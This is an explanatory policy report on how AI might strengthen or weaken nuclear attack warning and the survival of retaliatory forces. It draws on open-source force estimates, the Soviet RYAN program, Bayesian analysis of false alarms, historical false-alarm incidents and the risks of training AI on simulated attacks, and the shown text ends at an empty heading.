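# AI, nuclear attack warning and the survival of retaliatory forces

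## What does nuclear retaliation depend on?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Between great powers, the threat is credible only if the victim of a surprise attack could still strike back. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, therefore built weapons that would be hard to find or destroy, and sensors to detect an attack while there is still time to act. China is now expanding its own forces and warning sensors. Artificial intelligence (AI) could help a state recognize an attack, but it could also help an attacker find the weapons that state would need to retaliate.

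### First strikes, second strikes and stability

A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the opponent has used nuclear weapons, and a second strike is the attacked state's retaliation. Counterforce means targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The most ambitious counterforce attack is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy so much of an arsenal that the attacker could bear the retaliation. Loss (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that the attacker would have to be certain of destroying or disabling every weapon, because one working warhead could do unacceptable damage.

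Survivability is the likelihood that a nuclear force remains usable after an attack on it. To retaliate, a country needs weapons that survive the attack, leaders who can send orders to them, and warheads that reach their targets. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways to defeat retaliation: destroying the weapons, disabling the nuclear command, control and communications network (NC3) that carries warnings to leaders and orders to forces, and shooting down the retaliating missiles in flight.

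Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear state gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Part of it depends only on each side's hardware. Loss uses "first-strike stability" for the comparison between the harm a state would suffer if it struck first and the harm it would suffer if it struck second, given the forces on both sides, and "crisis stability" for the wider question that includes fear and misperception.

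The number of warheads on a missile affects the incentives on both sides. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each underground missile silo. The American Minuteman III carries one warhead, so the attacker uses two warheads to destroy one. Russia's aging RS-20V can carry up to ten, so the same two could destroy ten. This makes the RS-20V a more tempting target and gives a Russian leader who expects an attack more reason to fire early. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that about 40 of these missiles remain, probably carrying fewer warheads than they could hold.

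### How each kind of weapon survives

A silo protects its missile with concrete and steel, but its location is known, so the missile survives an attack only if the silo withstands the blast or the missile has already been launched. The United States has 450 silos, of which 400 hold missiles and 50 are empty but ready to take stored ones, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). An attacker would have to target all 450. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* makes this the main case for silos: without them, an enemy could destroy American bombers and submarines at their bases with relatively few weapons. That argument is strong for forces at base when an attack comes, but it hardly applies to submarines already at sea.

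Mobile launchers, the heavy vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, survive by moving and hiding. Crews can park them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and a position that was correct an hour ago may now be useless to an attacker. Russia and China operate them, but the United States does not. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributed this, on 80,000 Hours, to how the public would react to nuclear missiles on the highway.

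Ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles, are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and light, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and designers have spent decades making the submarines quiet. Each submarine carries so much firepower that an attack that misses even one has probably failed.

Bombers survive by taking off, or by scattering to more airfields than the enemy can target. They need more warning than any missile in a silo. Unlike missiles, they can turn back, so a leader can send them into the air before deciding whether to attack.

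### Who relies on what

The three largest arsenals combine these methods in different proportions. The table gives estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. For the United States and Russia, the first three rows show warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, so its figures in those rows are for warheads assigned to each kind of launcher.

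| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 892 | 509 |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 704 | 72 |
| Bombers | 300 | 200 | 20 |
| All deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

Submarines carry about 58 percent of deployed American warheads, excluding roughly 100 short-range bombs in Europe. Russia keeps half of its deployed strategic warheads on land, in silos and on mobile launchers. China relies even more on land-based missiles, assigning them over four-fifths of its stockpile. Its intercontinental forces include 132 mobile launchers and 320 silos for newer solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. The US Defense Department believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields.

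The Chinese figures are the least certain in the table. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos, and nobody outside China has shown publicly that the missiles there carry warheads. The American and Russian figures are more certain, but they are becoming less so because New START, the treaty that once obliged both countries to exchange data on their deployed forces, expired in February 2026.

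### Peacetime and crisis

An arsenal's survivability changes with its level of alert. Kristensen and Korda estimate that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 ballistic missile warheads on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Crews could fire these within minutes. Most of the world's other warheads are in bunkers or at air bases, and an enemy has plenty of time to learn those locations.

On an ordinary day American and Russian bombers carry no nuclear weapons. The United States kept armed bombers by the runway during the Cold War but no longer does. Mobile launchers spend much of peacetime in garrisons that commercial satellites can photograph. Submarines return to port for repairs, supplies and fresh crews. Outside analysts commonly estimate that eight to ten of the 14 American missile submarines are on patrol at any time. If the navy spreads its 970 deployed warheads evenly over the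 dozen submarines that are not in long overhaul, roughly 650 to 800 warheads are at sea. Britain keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol, with about 40 warheads.

China depends most on having time to prepare, because its crews would have to bring warheads out of storage and fit them to missiles. Some US officials have privately said that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but Kristensen and colleagues found no confirmation of this. They think President Xi Jinping's purge of Rocket Force commanders makes him less likely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

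In a crisis, submarines put to sea and mobile launchers leave their garrisons. American bombers practice moving between small airfields, some of them in Canada, so that an attacker has more places to hit. The United States adjusts its readiness on a five-step scale of defense readiness conditions, or DEFCON, and reached the second-highest step during the Cuban Missile Crisis. These preparations take hours or days and depend on strategic warning, meaning signs that an opponent is getting ready to attack, rather than tactical warning, the sensor evidence that missiles have been launched.

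Dispersing launchers makes a force safer, but it can also frighten the other side into an alert of its own, because a state that scatters its launchers out of fear looks much like one preparing to fire them. In a hypothetical first-strike scenario that Hays (2026) uses in *On the Precipice* to test the American command system, one of the early signs of danger is that Russian mobile missiles leave their bases.

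### From the first sensor to the launch order

The best-documented warning chain is the American one, which starts with infrared satellites in high orbit. They detect the intense heat of a missile's rocket motor soon after launch, but can track the missile only for the few minutes that the motor burns. After that, the warheads coast through space, giving off far less heat.

Large radars on the ground take over. Sites in Alaska, Greenland and northern England cover the short routes over the Arctic, and others in Massachusetts and California face the oceans. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile has to rise above a site's horizon before the radar can detect it. The radar then measures the missile's position and speed, which a computer can use to estimate where the warhead will land. Coverage to the south is thinner because the United States closed its radars in Texas and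 Georgia.

Using two kinds of sensor also guards against false alarms, which warning systems have produced before. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, sensors that work on different physical principles must both confirm an attack. For example, sunlight on a cloud might trigger a false detection by an infrared satellite but should not appear on radar.

Officers then assess the evidence in a series of conferences over secure lines. Hays describes an opening session on the warning data, a missile attack conference once the signs of a launch are firm, and a final conference to oversee any order to fire. The participants include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command center and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. They must judge whether the data show real missiles, decoys, a natural phenomenon or the work of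 a hacker.

The US president alone decides whether to retaliate. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president carries a card with codes that prove his identity. In Russia, President Putin's order apparently needs the signature of either the defense minister or the chief of the general staff.

If the U.S. president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command center turns the order into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including satellite and ordinary radio. Aircraft trailing long antennas transmit the message to submarines at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so the boats can receive it without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must agree before anyone can act on it. Russia has a backup network, Perimeter, for passing on launch orders if the usual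 links fail.

Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for missiles from submarines. Ignoring the Earth's curvature and the motor's burn time, a missile launched at 45 degrees over a distance R would fly for √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a submarine 2,000 kilometers away, that is a little under 11 minutes, and a submarine closer to the coast would leave less time.

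The steps above have to fit inside those minutes. The US Defense Department says China's new warning satellites can get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes of launch. If the same figure holds elsewhere, a 30-minute flight leaves about 26 minutes for radar confirmation, conferences, a decision, the order and the launch. A ten-minute flight leaves six or seven. Washington is near the coast, while the American silos are far inland, in the Great Plains and the northern Rockies, so a submarine attack would reach Washington's decision-makers sooner than it would reach the silos.

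### Firing on warning or waiting

A leader who receives a credible warning of nuclear attack can launch on warning or ride out the attack. Launch on warning means firing on sensor evidence, before the attacking warheads arrive. This lets the state use silo-based missiles that the attack might destroy, but the sensors must be right, because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled. Ride-out means absorbing the attack and retaliating with what is left. This removes the danger of starting a war over a false alarm, but the state must trust that enough of its weapons and command network will survive.

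US documents usually use "launch under attack" to mean what other writers call launch on warning, but Hays uses it to mean waiting to launch until the first warheads have exploded.

Submarines at sea make it easier to wait, since they gain nothing from an early launch. Missiles in silos create pressure to launch early, because an attack could destroy them on the ground. The United States prepares both to wait and to fire on warning, and is deliberately vague about which it would do. Russia's published doctrine of 2024 lists "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" among the conditions for nuclear use, so Moscow at least claims the option of firing on warning. China has long planned to ride out an attack before retaliating and still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon believes it is acquiring the means to fire on warning as well. Doing so would be consistent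 with China's promise only if the warning were true.

### Where AI comes in

Four kinds of AI matter to this contest. The most familiar is pattern recognition in sensor data. A program learns from many examples to pick out a certain object or signal, such as a missile plume against bright cloud or a launcher in a satellite photograph of a forest. Loss quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, as saying that AI lets an analyst "find the needle in the haystack."

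Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Suppose the odds that a missile is in flight start at one in a thousand, and a satellite detects a signal that is a hundred times more likely if a missile is in flight than if not. The odds rise to one in ten. If an independent radar then detects a signal of the same strength, they rise to ten to one in favor. This calculation fails if the same thing can fool both sensors. Hays expects AI to help many radars and satellites work as a single network that divides up the tracking even when some of them are damaged or jammed.

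Decision aids are programs that summarize a situation, predict what will happen next or compare options for a commander. Hays thinks clearer warning data could give leaders more time to confer, but also reports that other experts worry automated advice at this stage raises the risk of miscalculation. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions and that people would stay in control of every step critical to nuclear use. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI in NC3 now mainly does support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance and running training simulators, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

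The last kind is AI that speeds up weapons research, which it can do without being connected to a warning system or satellite feed. It helps engineers design better sensors, interceptors or decoys, and it might find methods of detection that nobody has thought of. Winter-Levy raised that possibility on 80,000 Hours and said it is very hard to reason about in advance. Analysts can test a claim about better sonar against the physics of sound in water, but they have much less information for judging an invention that does not exist yet.

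AI could strengthen or weaken a state's ability to retaliate. By detecting an attack sooner and more reliably, it could give a leader time to save forces that would otherwise be destroyed, or the confidence to wait out a doubtful alarm. But it could also help an attacker find hidden launchers and submarines, disrupt the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept the warheads fired in response. Better search would add little to the threat against silos, because an enemy already knows where they are. It would matter a great deal to Russia and China if it could find launchers on land, and to the United States if it could find submarines.

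## What can AI add to nuclear attack warning?

AI has more room to save time in strategic warning, before a launch, than in tactical warning, after one. Analysts looking for signs that an opponent is preparing to attack have far more material than they can read. Once missiles are in the air, warning relies on a small number of specialized sensors, and computers already do most of the initial processing. However, AI's conclusions about an opponent's preparations are harder to check than its conclusions about a launch.

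### Looking for preparations

An analyst watching for an attack wants to know whether mobile launchers have left their garrisons, how many submarines are out of port and whether bombers have moved. Radio traffic is also useful because, even if the messages are encrypted, their number, timing and origin can show that a headquarters is unusually busy.

First, image recognition software can count the vehicles, aircraft and submarines in each new satellite picture. Counting empty submarine berths is far easier than finding the submarines at sea. The US military has worked on such software since at least 2017, when it started Project Maven to find objects in surveillance data. A second program can then learn what is normal for each base and flag anything unusual. Suppose a port usually has three to five of its eight submarines at sea, and one morning seven are gone. That might be an exercise.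 If bombers also moved that week and radio traffic doubled, the combination would be much rarer, and a program could notice it even if a different office held each piece of information.

AI could provide warning hours earlier. If satellites photograph a garrison every six hours, a departure goes unseen for three hours on average. If an analyst needs two hours to reach the picture and a program needs five minutes, AI saves almost two hours. AI cannot shorten the three-hour wait, which depends on the number of satellites and, for ordinary cameras, on clouds and darkness. China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance or reconnaissance by the end of 2024, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). For a country with that many satellites, reading the pictures is more likely to be the bottleneck.

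It is harder for AI to explain a change in an opponent's activity than to detect it. No state has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so a program has no examples of what the preparations look like. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023), a study by the research organization CNA for the US State Department, points out that most of the available training data come from peacetime, while the system would matter most in a crisis. In a crisis almost everything looks unusual, including an opponent's purely defensive steps.

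### The Soviet RYAN program

Soviet intelligence tried to automate part of this judgment in the 1980s. Its RYAN program, named with the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack," looked for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a first strike. The KGB told its officers abroad to report on things like lights burning late in government ministries, blood donation drives and the movements of senior officials.

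The KGB also had a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, based on what Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to that. Soviet officials considered a score of 60 safe and anything below 40 dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

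That number measured relative strength, so reading it as a warning of an attack meant assuming that the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead. The reports from abroad had a different fault. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, said that his colleagues did not believe in the threat but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence of the threat.

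Faster software would not have made the RYAN reports more accurate. A modern system would have better data, such as satellite images, which do not depend on an officer's wish to satisfy headquarters. But people would still have to choose which signs count, and a program trained on analysts' past judgments may absorb their assumptions, much as RYAN's weights reflected the beliefs of the people who set them.

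### Recognizing a launch

Once a missile is in the air, the first task is to tell its hot exhaust plume from sunlit clouds, fires and other sources of heat. Hays recounts that American satellites had software for this by the 1970s. Machine learning could improve on it by comparing a signal's infrared signature with those of known missiles. This is one of several uses that Agahi (2026) describes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. AI could also monitor the sensors for strange readings that point to a fault. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so this may be one of the more useful jobs for AI, and it requires no judgment about an enemy's intentions.

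AI would save little time in confirming a launch. The older American warning satellites, built under the Defense Support Program, turn six times a minute and scan each spot every ten seconds. If better software could confirm a launch after three scans rather than five, it would save 20 seconds. But confirming a launch sooner means using less evidence, and designers could instead keep all five scans and use the software to reject more false signals.

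Physics also limits how early a satellite can detect a missile and establish where it will land. Clouds and water vapor hide much of the plume near the ground, and a missile that gains speed at 10 meters per second every second needs about 45 seconds to climb 10 kilometers. Even after that, the missile's destination cannot be established until the motor stops, because no analysis of the early burn can reveal when the burn will end. On a flat Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance of v²/g, where v is its speed at the end of the burn. At 6 kilometers per second, that is about 3,700 kilometers. Ten more seconds of thrust at 50 meters per second squared would raise the speed to 6.5 kilometers per second and the distance to about 4,300 kilometers.

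The most specific public figures are for China. The US Department of Defense says China's Huoyan-1 satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. If detection takes the full 90 seconds, one and a half to two and a half minutes remain between detection and alert. Instant analysis could save no more than that, and probably saves much less, because the satellite spends part of that time observing the missile's burn.

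### Tracking warheads and gliders

Radars have to distinguish missiles and warheads from satellites, debris and stray echoes. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify likely missiles from their speed, shape and altitude. Agahi presents this as a way to reduce false tracks so that operators can concentrate on credible ones.

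Warning systems also need to count incoming missiles, because one missile and two hundred call for different responses. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, says its existing tools have difficulty distinguishing objects that are close together. The problem is partly analysis and partly optics. A telescope with a half-meter mirror, working at an infrared wavelength of 10 micrometers, blurs together objects less than about 24 meters apart at a distance of 1,000 kilometers. Software can sometimes separate the overlapping spots if the signal is strong, but a larger mirror or a closer satellite is more dependable.

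Hypersonic gliders are harder still. A rocket lifts the glider, which then flies through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can turn on the way. It spends most of its flight much lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars detect it later. Because the Earth is curved, a radar can detect a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometers from about 800 kilometers away. At 3 kilometers per second, the glider would cover that distance in four and a half minutes. The same radar could detect a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers from about 3,400 kilometers away, which at 6 kilometers per second leaves about nine minutes.

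The glider's turns create a second problem. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 meters per second squared, then t seconds after the last measurement it may be up to 5t² meters from its straight-line forecast position. That is 500 meters after ten seconds and 18 kilometers after a minute. AI might narrow the forecast by learning how gliders usually fly, but there are few foreign test flights to learn from, and an enemy can choose an unusual path. Measuring more often is a more reliable improvement, but it requires more sensors.

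Hays describes a US shift from a few large satellites in high orbit to a mixture that includes many smaller ones closer to Earth, some meant specifically to track hypersonic weapons. AI could help hand a target from one satellite to the next, but it cannot make up for the lack of a suitable sensor covering a given direction. The southern approaches to the United States have thin radar coverage, and in 2021 China tested a glider that traveled partly through orbit and could approach that way. Infrared satellites might detect the launch, but better software would not provide the missing radar confirmation.

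### Combining sensors and briefing leaders

Sensor fusion can also make a measurement more precise. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the random error to a tenth of a single measurement's.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which warns the United States and Canada of attack, has a system of this kind called Pathfinder. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data was previously kept in separate systems. NORAD says operators now assess threats faster, though the primer doesn't give the time saved in minutes.

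Adding sensors does not necessarily make the evidence more trustworthy. The military certifies its main infrared warning satellites for nuclear use through a demanding process meant to rule out ambiguity and error. Many of the newer satellites that could contribute data have not been certified this way. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to this lower-quality data when a signal from the certified satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Anyone who writes a program to combine the data has to answer that question by assigning a weight to each source.

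The step after fusion is attack characterization, officers' term for working out how many weapons are coming, what they are aimed at and who sent them. McDonnell and colleagues list ways AI could help, such as inferring the attacker's targeting strategy or calculating which response options the attack would eliminate, but they had not found any state pursuing them. A language model could then condense the results into a short briefing. Saving two minutes at this stage would matter most when the missile's flight time is short, such as ten minutes.

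A quick, accurate summary can still omit what the leader most needs to know. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a real threat. A single missile launched from a known test range when tensions are low means something different from the same missile launched during a war. A program could receive both the launch site and the level of tension, but RYAN's designers found it very hard to put into numbers how much such facts should count.

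### What the United States uses and plans

In June 2018 Reuters reported that the US military was increasing spending on a secret effort to use AI to anticipate the launch of nuclear-capable missiles. Officials described several classified programs that would scan satellite images and other data for signs of launch preparations. The effort also aimed to track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, so from the beginning the research served attack as well as warning. Reuters established that the programs existed through more than half a dozen anonymous sources, but reported that they had not yet succeeded.

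Public knowledge of what followed is patchy. The most systematic survey is still the one by McDonnell and colleagues, who searched open sources in English, Russian and Chinese up to 2022 and assigned a likelihood to each use of AI they found. They use "almost certainly" for a likelihood of at least 95 percent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent.

| | Strategic warning | Tactical warning |
|---|---|---|
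| United States | Probably exploring AI that collects data on the risk of aggression | Definitely uses older, rule-based AI to combine sensor data |
| Russia | Almost certainly uses AI to model the military and political situation | Very likely working on AI for its warning radars |
| China | Roughly even chance that it is pursuing AI for warning | Roughly even chance that it is pursuing AI for warning |

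The American entry for tactical warning is the best supported, since one of the researchers had visited the radar on Cape Cod. The researchers could not tell whether the United States had moved beyond rule-based programs, which follow instructions written by people and always give the same answer to the same data. Mishra and Reiner also describe missile warning as rule-based, with people checking the results. The American entry for strategic warning is much weaker, because the researchers inferred it partly from the models that universities were already building to predict conflicts.

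Newer American projects are mostly plans or prototypes. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories from clutter. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to fuse data on space and missile threats into a continuously updated picture. Proposals for the project, called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, were due that same month, so it is not yet a capability. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also want AI in the command system for Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense.

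Analysts disagree about how fast the Pentagon is bringing AI into nuclear operations. Its 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI directly, and Mishra and Reiner see the contrast with Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress as a sign of momentum. But in June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, with some work continuing on the cybersecurity of NC3. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

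The later assessment is compatible with Strategic Command's statement. The command said it needed data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward using AI in nuclear systems, which implies that much of the work lay ahead. But the low priority applies mainly to systems labeled nuclear. The Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis in its 2026 war with Iran, and the same kind of tool can count launchers at a Russian or Chinese base. Strategic warning may therefore benefit from AI even if no nuclear program uses it.

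### Russia and China

Russia's best-documented use of AI is also in strategic warning. The National Defense Management Center in Moscow reportedly has software that combines information into a common picture and models how the military and political situation may develop, including the balance of forces. RYAN's model was meant to do something similar. The published evidence comes mainly from a 2020 Russian news report and an earlier CNA study. It is enough to believe that a system exists, but there is little evidence of how well it predicts. McDonnell and colleagues suspect that many Russian decision aids are fairly simple.

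In 2021, the Russian news agency TASS reported that an upgrade would add AI to the radars that give Russia tactical warning of a missile attack, to help them measure and assess incoming threats. TASS was describing a plan, and its report predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

China's progress is easier to document because satellites and radars are hard to hide. China probably added two more Huoyan-1 satellites to its warning network in 2024 and early 2025. They orbit in step with the Earth's rotation, which lets them watch the same region continuously. Large ground-based radars can detect missiles thousands of kilometers away and probably confirm the satellites' alerts. The Department of Defense calls China's planned form of launch on warning an "early warning counterstrike" and expects Chinese forces to keep training for it through the rest of the decade.

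The department describes these advances without mentioning AI, and McDonnell and colleagues found no credible Chinese source showing that the warning system uses it. They base their estimate of even odds on the Chinese military's general enthusiasm for AI, its attention to American spending on early warning and its complaints about weak detection. Until recently China had few sensors that could detect a distant launch, and new satellites and radars alone can explain the minutes of warning it has gained so far.

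## How far can an AI-assisted warning be trusted?

A warning system that seldom makes mistakes can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because nuclear attacks are even rarer than its mistakes. Medical screening has the same problem. In an example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), 1 percent of the women screened have breast cancer. Mammograms detect 80 percent of those cancers but give a positive result for 10 percent of healthy women, so only about 7 percent of the women who test positive have cancer. Statisticians call the 1 percent the base rate, and people tend to neglect it when they judge a test result.

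### What a single alarm is worth

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the accuracy of the test. Let p be the probability of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The probability that an alarm is real is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The numbers here are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true values. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10 million, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 100,000 days, or about every 274 years. In 10 million days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

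Perfect detection would leave the chance that an alarm is real at about 1 percent, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 9 percent. To make alarms more believable, AI would have to reject more false ones rather than catch the few attacks that the system now misses.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm is about 99 percent likely to be real. How far leaders should believe tactical warning therefore depends partly on strategic warning. If a program like the Soviet RYAN model wrongly convinced leaders that an attack was likely, a false alarm the next day would look almost certain to be real.

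The 99 percent figure also depends on false alarms staying as rare as in peacetime. They might become more common in a crisis, when both sides move forces, jam each other's equipment and perhaps fire conventional missiles. If false alarms became 100 times more frequent, an alarm would have about a 50 percent chance of being real.

### Two sensors and one verdict

Suppose a radar also detects 99 percent of attacks and has an independent false-alarm chance of 1 in 1,000. If it confirms the satellite's alarm on an ordinary day, the probability of a real attack rises from 1 percent to about 91 percent. But if the radar repeats the satellite's errors half the time, the probability rises to only about 2 percent. Even if it repeats just 1 percent of those errors, the probability rises to only 47 percent.

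This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, since an infrared satellite and a radar have few errors in common. But requiring both to detect an attack raises the chance of missing one. If each sensor detects 99 percent of attacks, both together detect 98 percent, which doubles the misses. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley in War on the Rocks, describes this problem in the American satellites that detect nuclear explosions. If the ground software waits for detections from several sensors, the system is less likely to report a real explosion. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome."

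Sensor fusion can undo the protection of a second sensor. Under dual phenomenology, a satellite alarm stays unconfirmed until radar also detects the attack, however strong the satellite's signal. A fusion program combines the evidence, so a strong signal from one sensor can outweigh the other's failure to detect anything. In the crisis example, the estimated chance of an attack was 99 percent after the satellite alarm alone, and it falls only to about 50 percent if the radar then finds nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but unlike the two-sensor rule, it depends on somebody's guess that the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 1,000.

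Fusion can also introduce shared errors into the sensor readings. If one program, trained on one set of simulated attacks, interprets both the infrared and the radar data, a flaw in the simulation can distort both readings. An officer who receives only the program's final score cannot tell whether one sensor or both detected the missile.

### China's hopes for AI

Some Chinese experts see sensor fusion and AI as a way to reduce false alarms without losing time. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation study, reviews Chinese military and technical writing on the subject. Several of the analysts it covers expect AI to improve sensor data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders longer to decide. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang have proposed fusing data from many sensors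 to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically.

Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks dual phenomenology safeguards, although its new satellites and radars would allow it to apply the rule. Most of the remedies they found are technical, such as comparing several scans before accepting a target or studying the natural sources of radiation that trigger infrared satellites. They found few proposals for political or procedural checks, which might slow a response. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missing an attack, while American analysts worried more about false alarms.

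This is reasonable evidence about what Chinese engineers want, but weak evidence about launch procedures. A rule about who must confirm an attack would probably be secret, and engineers could publish on fusion whether or not such a rule existed. The United States also fuses warning data while keeping dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot judge China's rules with high confidence. They would change their view if there were evidence that operators use fused results only as advice, or that each type of sensor has separate algorithms, so that operators could still compare independent assessments.

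Chinese experts know the history of false alarms. In 2021 a writer in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, cited the incidents of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation.

### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that the sensors had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

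The fault on June 3, 1980, was also in the American computers, not the sensors. Screens showed a few incoming missiles and then many more, and the numbers differed between command centers. A failed chip in the communications equipment was putting random 2s into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors showed no attack.

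In both the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, officers found the error because they could check the original data instead of relying on the display. That check would have been much harder if they could have seen the data only through a fusion program. AI might have noticed that the missile counts in 1980 made no sense, but a simple rule could have done the same. The 1979 training scenario would have been harder to catch because its designers meant it to look like an attack.

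On September 26, 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely detect five American missile launches, and the computer rated the alert as highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. He later explained that a real attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles. Ground radars found nothing in the minutes that followed. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the Soviet system did not use machine learning. He worries that an officer with more faith in the software would be less likely to do what Petrov did.

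On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora, and Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated his nuclear briefcase.

Dual phenomenology, the requirement that two different kinds of sensor confirm an attack, would not have helped in 1995, because a research rocket gives off heat and also appears on radar. A program that compared the signal with known missiles might have made things worse if the rocket resembled one of them. The radar operators needed the Norwegian letter announcing the launch, which had not reached them. An AI system with access to diplomatic messages could have matched the letter to the launch, but a clerk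 could also have told the radar station about the letter by telephone.

### Training on simulated attacks

Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so designers have to simulate one. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), separates the parts of the problem with good data from those without. Militaries have observed many ballistic missile tests and can fill some gaps with physical models of how rockets burn. They have much less data on hypersonic weapons, and little on how warning systems fail.

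A learning program can be accurate on examples like those in its training and fail badly on something new, a weakness engineers call brittleness. A simulator used for training produces only the false alarms its designers have thought of. One built before September 1983 might well have left out the alignment of satellite, sun and cloud that fooled the Soviet system. A real attack might be unfamiliar too, since an enemy could begin with jamming or cyberattacks, or launch missiles on an unusual path.

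Testing has the same limits as training. To be 95 percent confident that a system gives no more than one false alarm in 100,000 days, testers would have to run it for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm. They can run a simulator much faster than real time, but the result holds only as far as the simulator matches the world. Showing with the same confidence that the system detects at least 99 percent of attacks would take about 300 attacks without a miss. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that methods for testing military AI were at a very early stage, and NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for reviews that cover these risks.

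Operators can learn more about a new program by running it beside an existing system for years without letting the program issue alarms. That would show how it handles ordinary satellite launches, fires and sensor faults, but not how it would perform in a war.

### Deceiving the sensors

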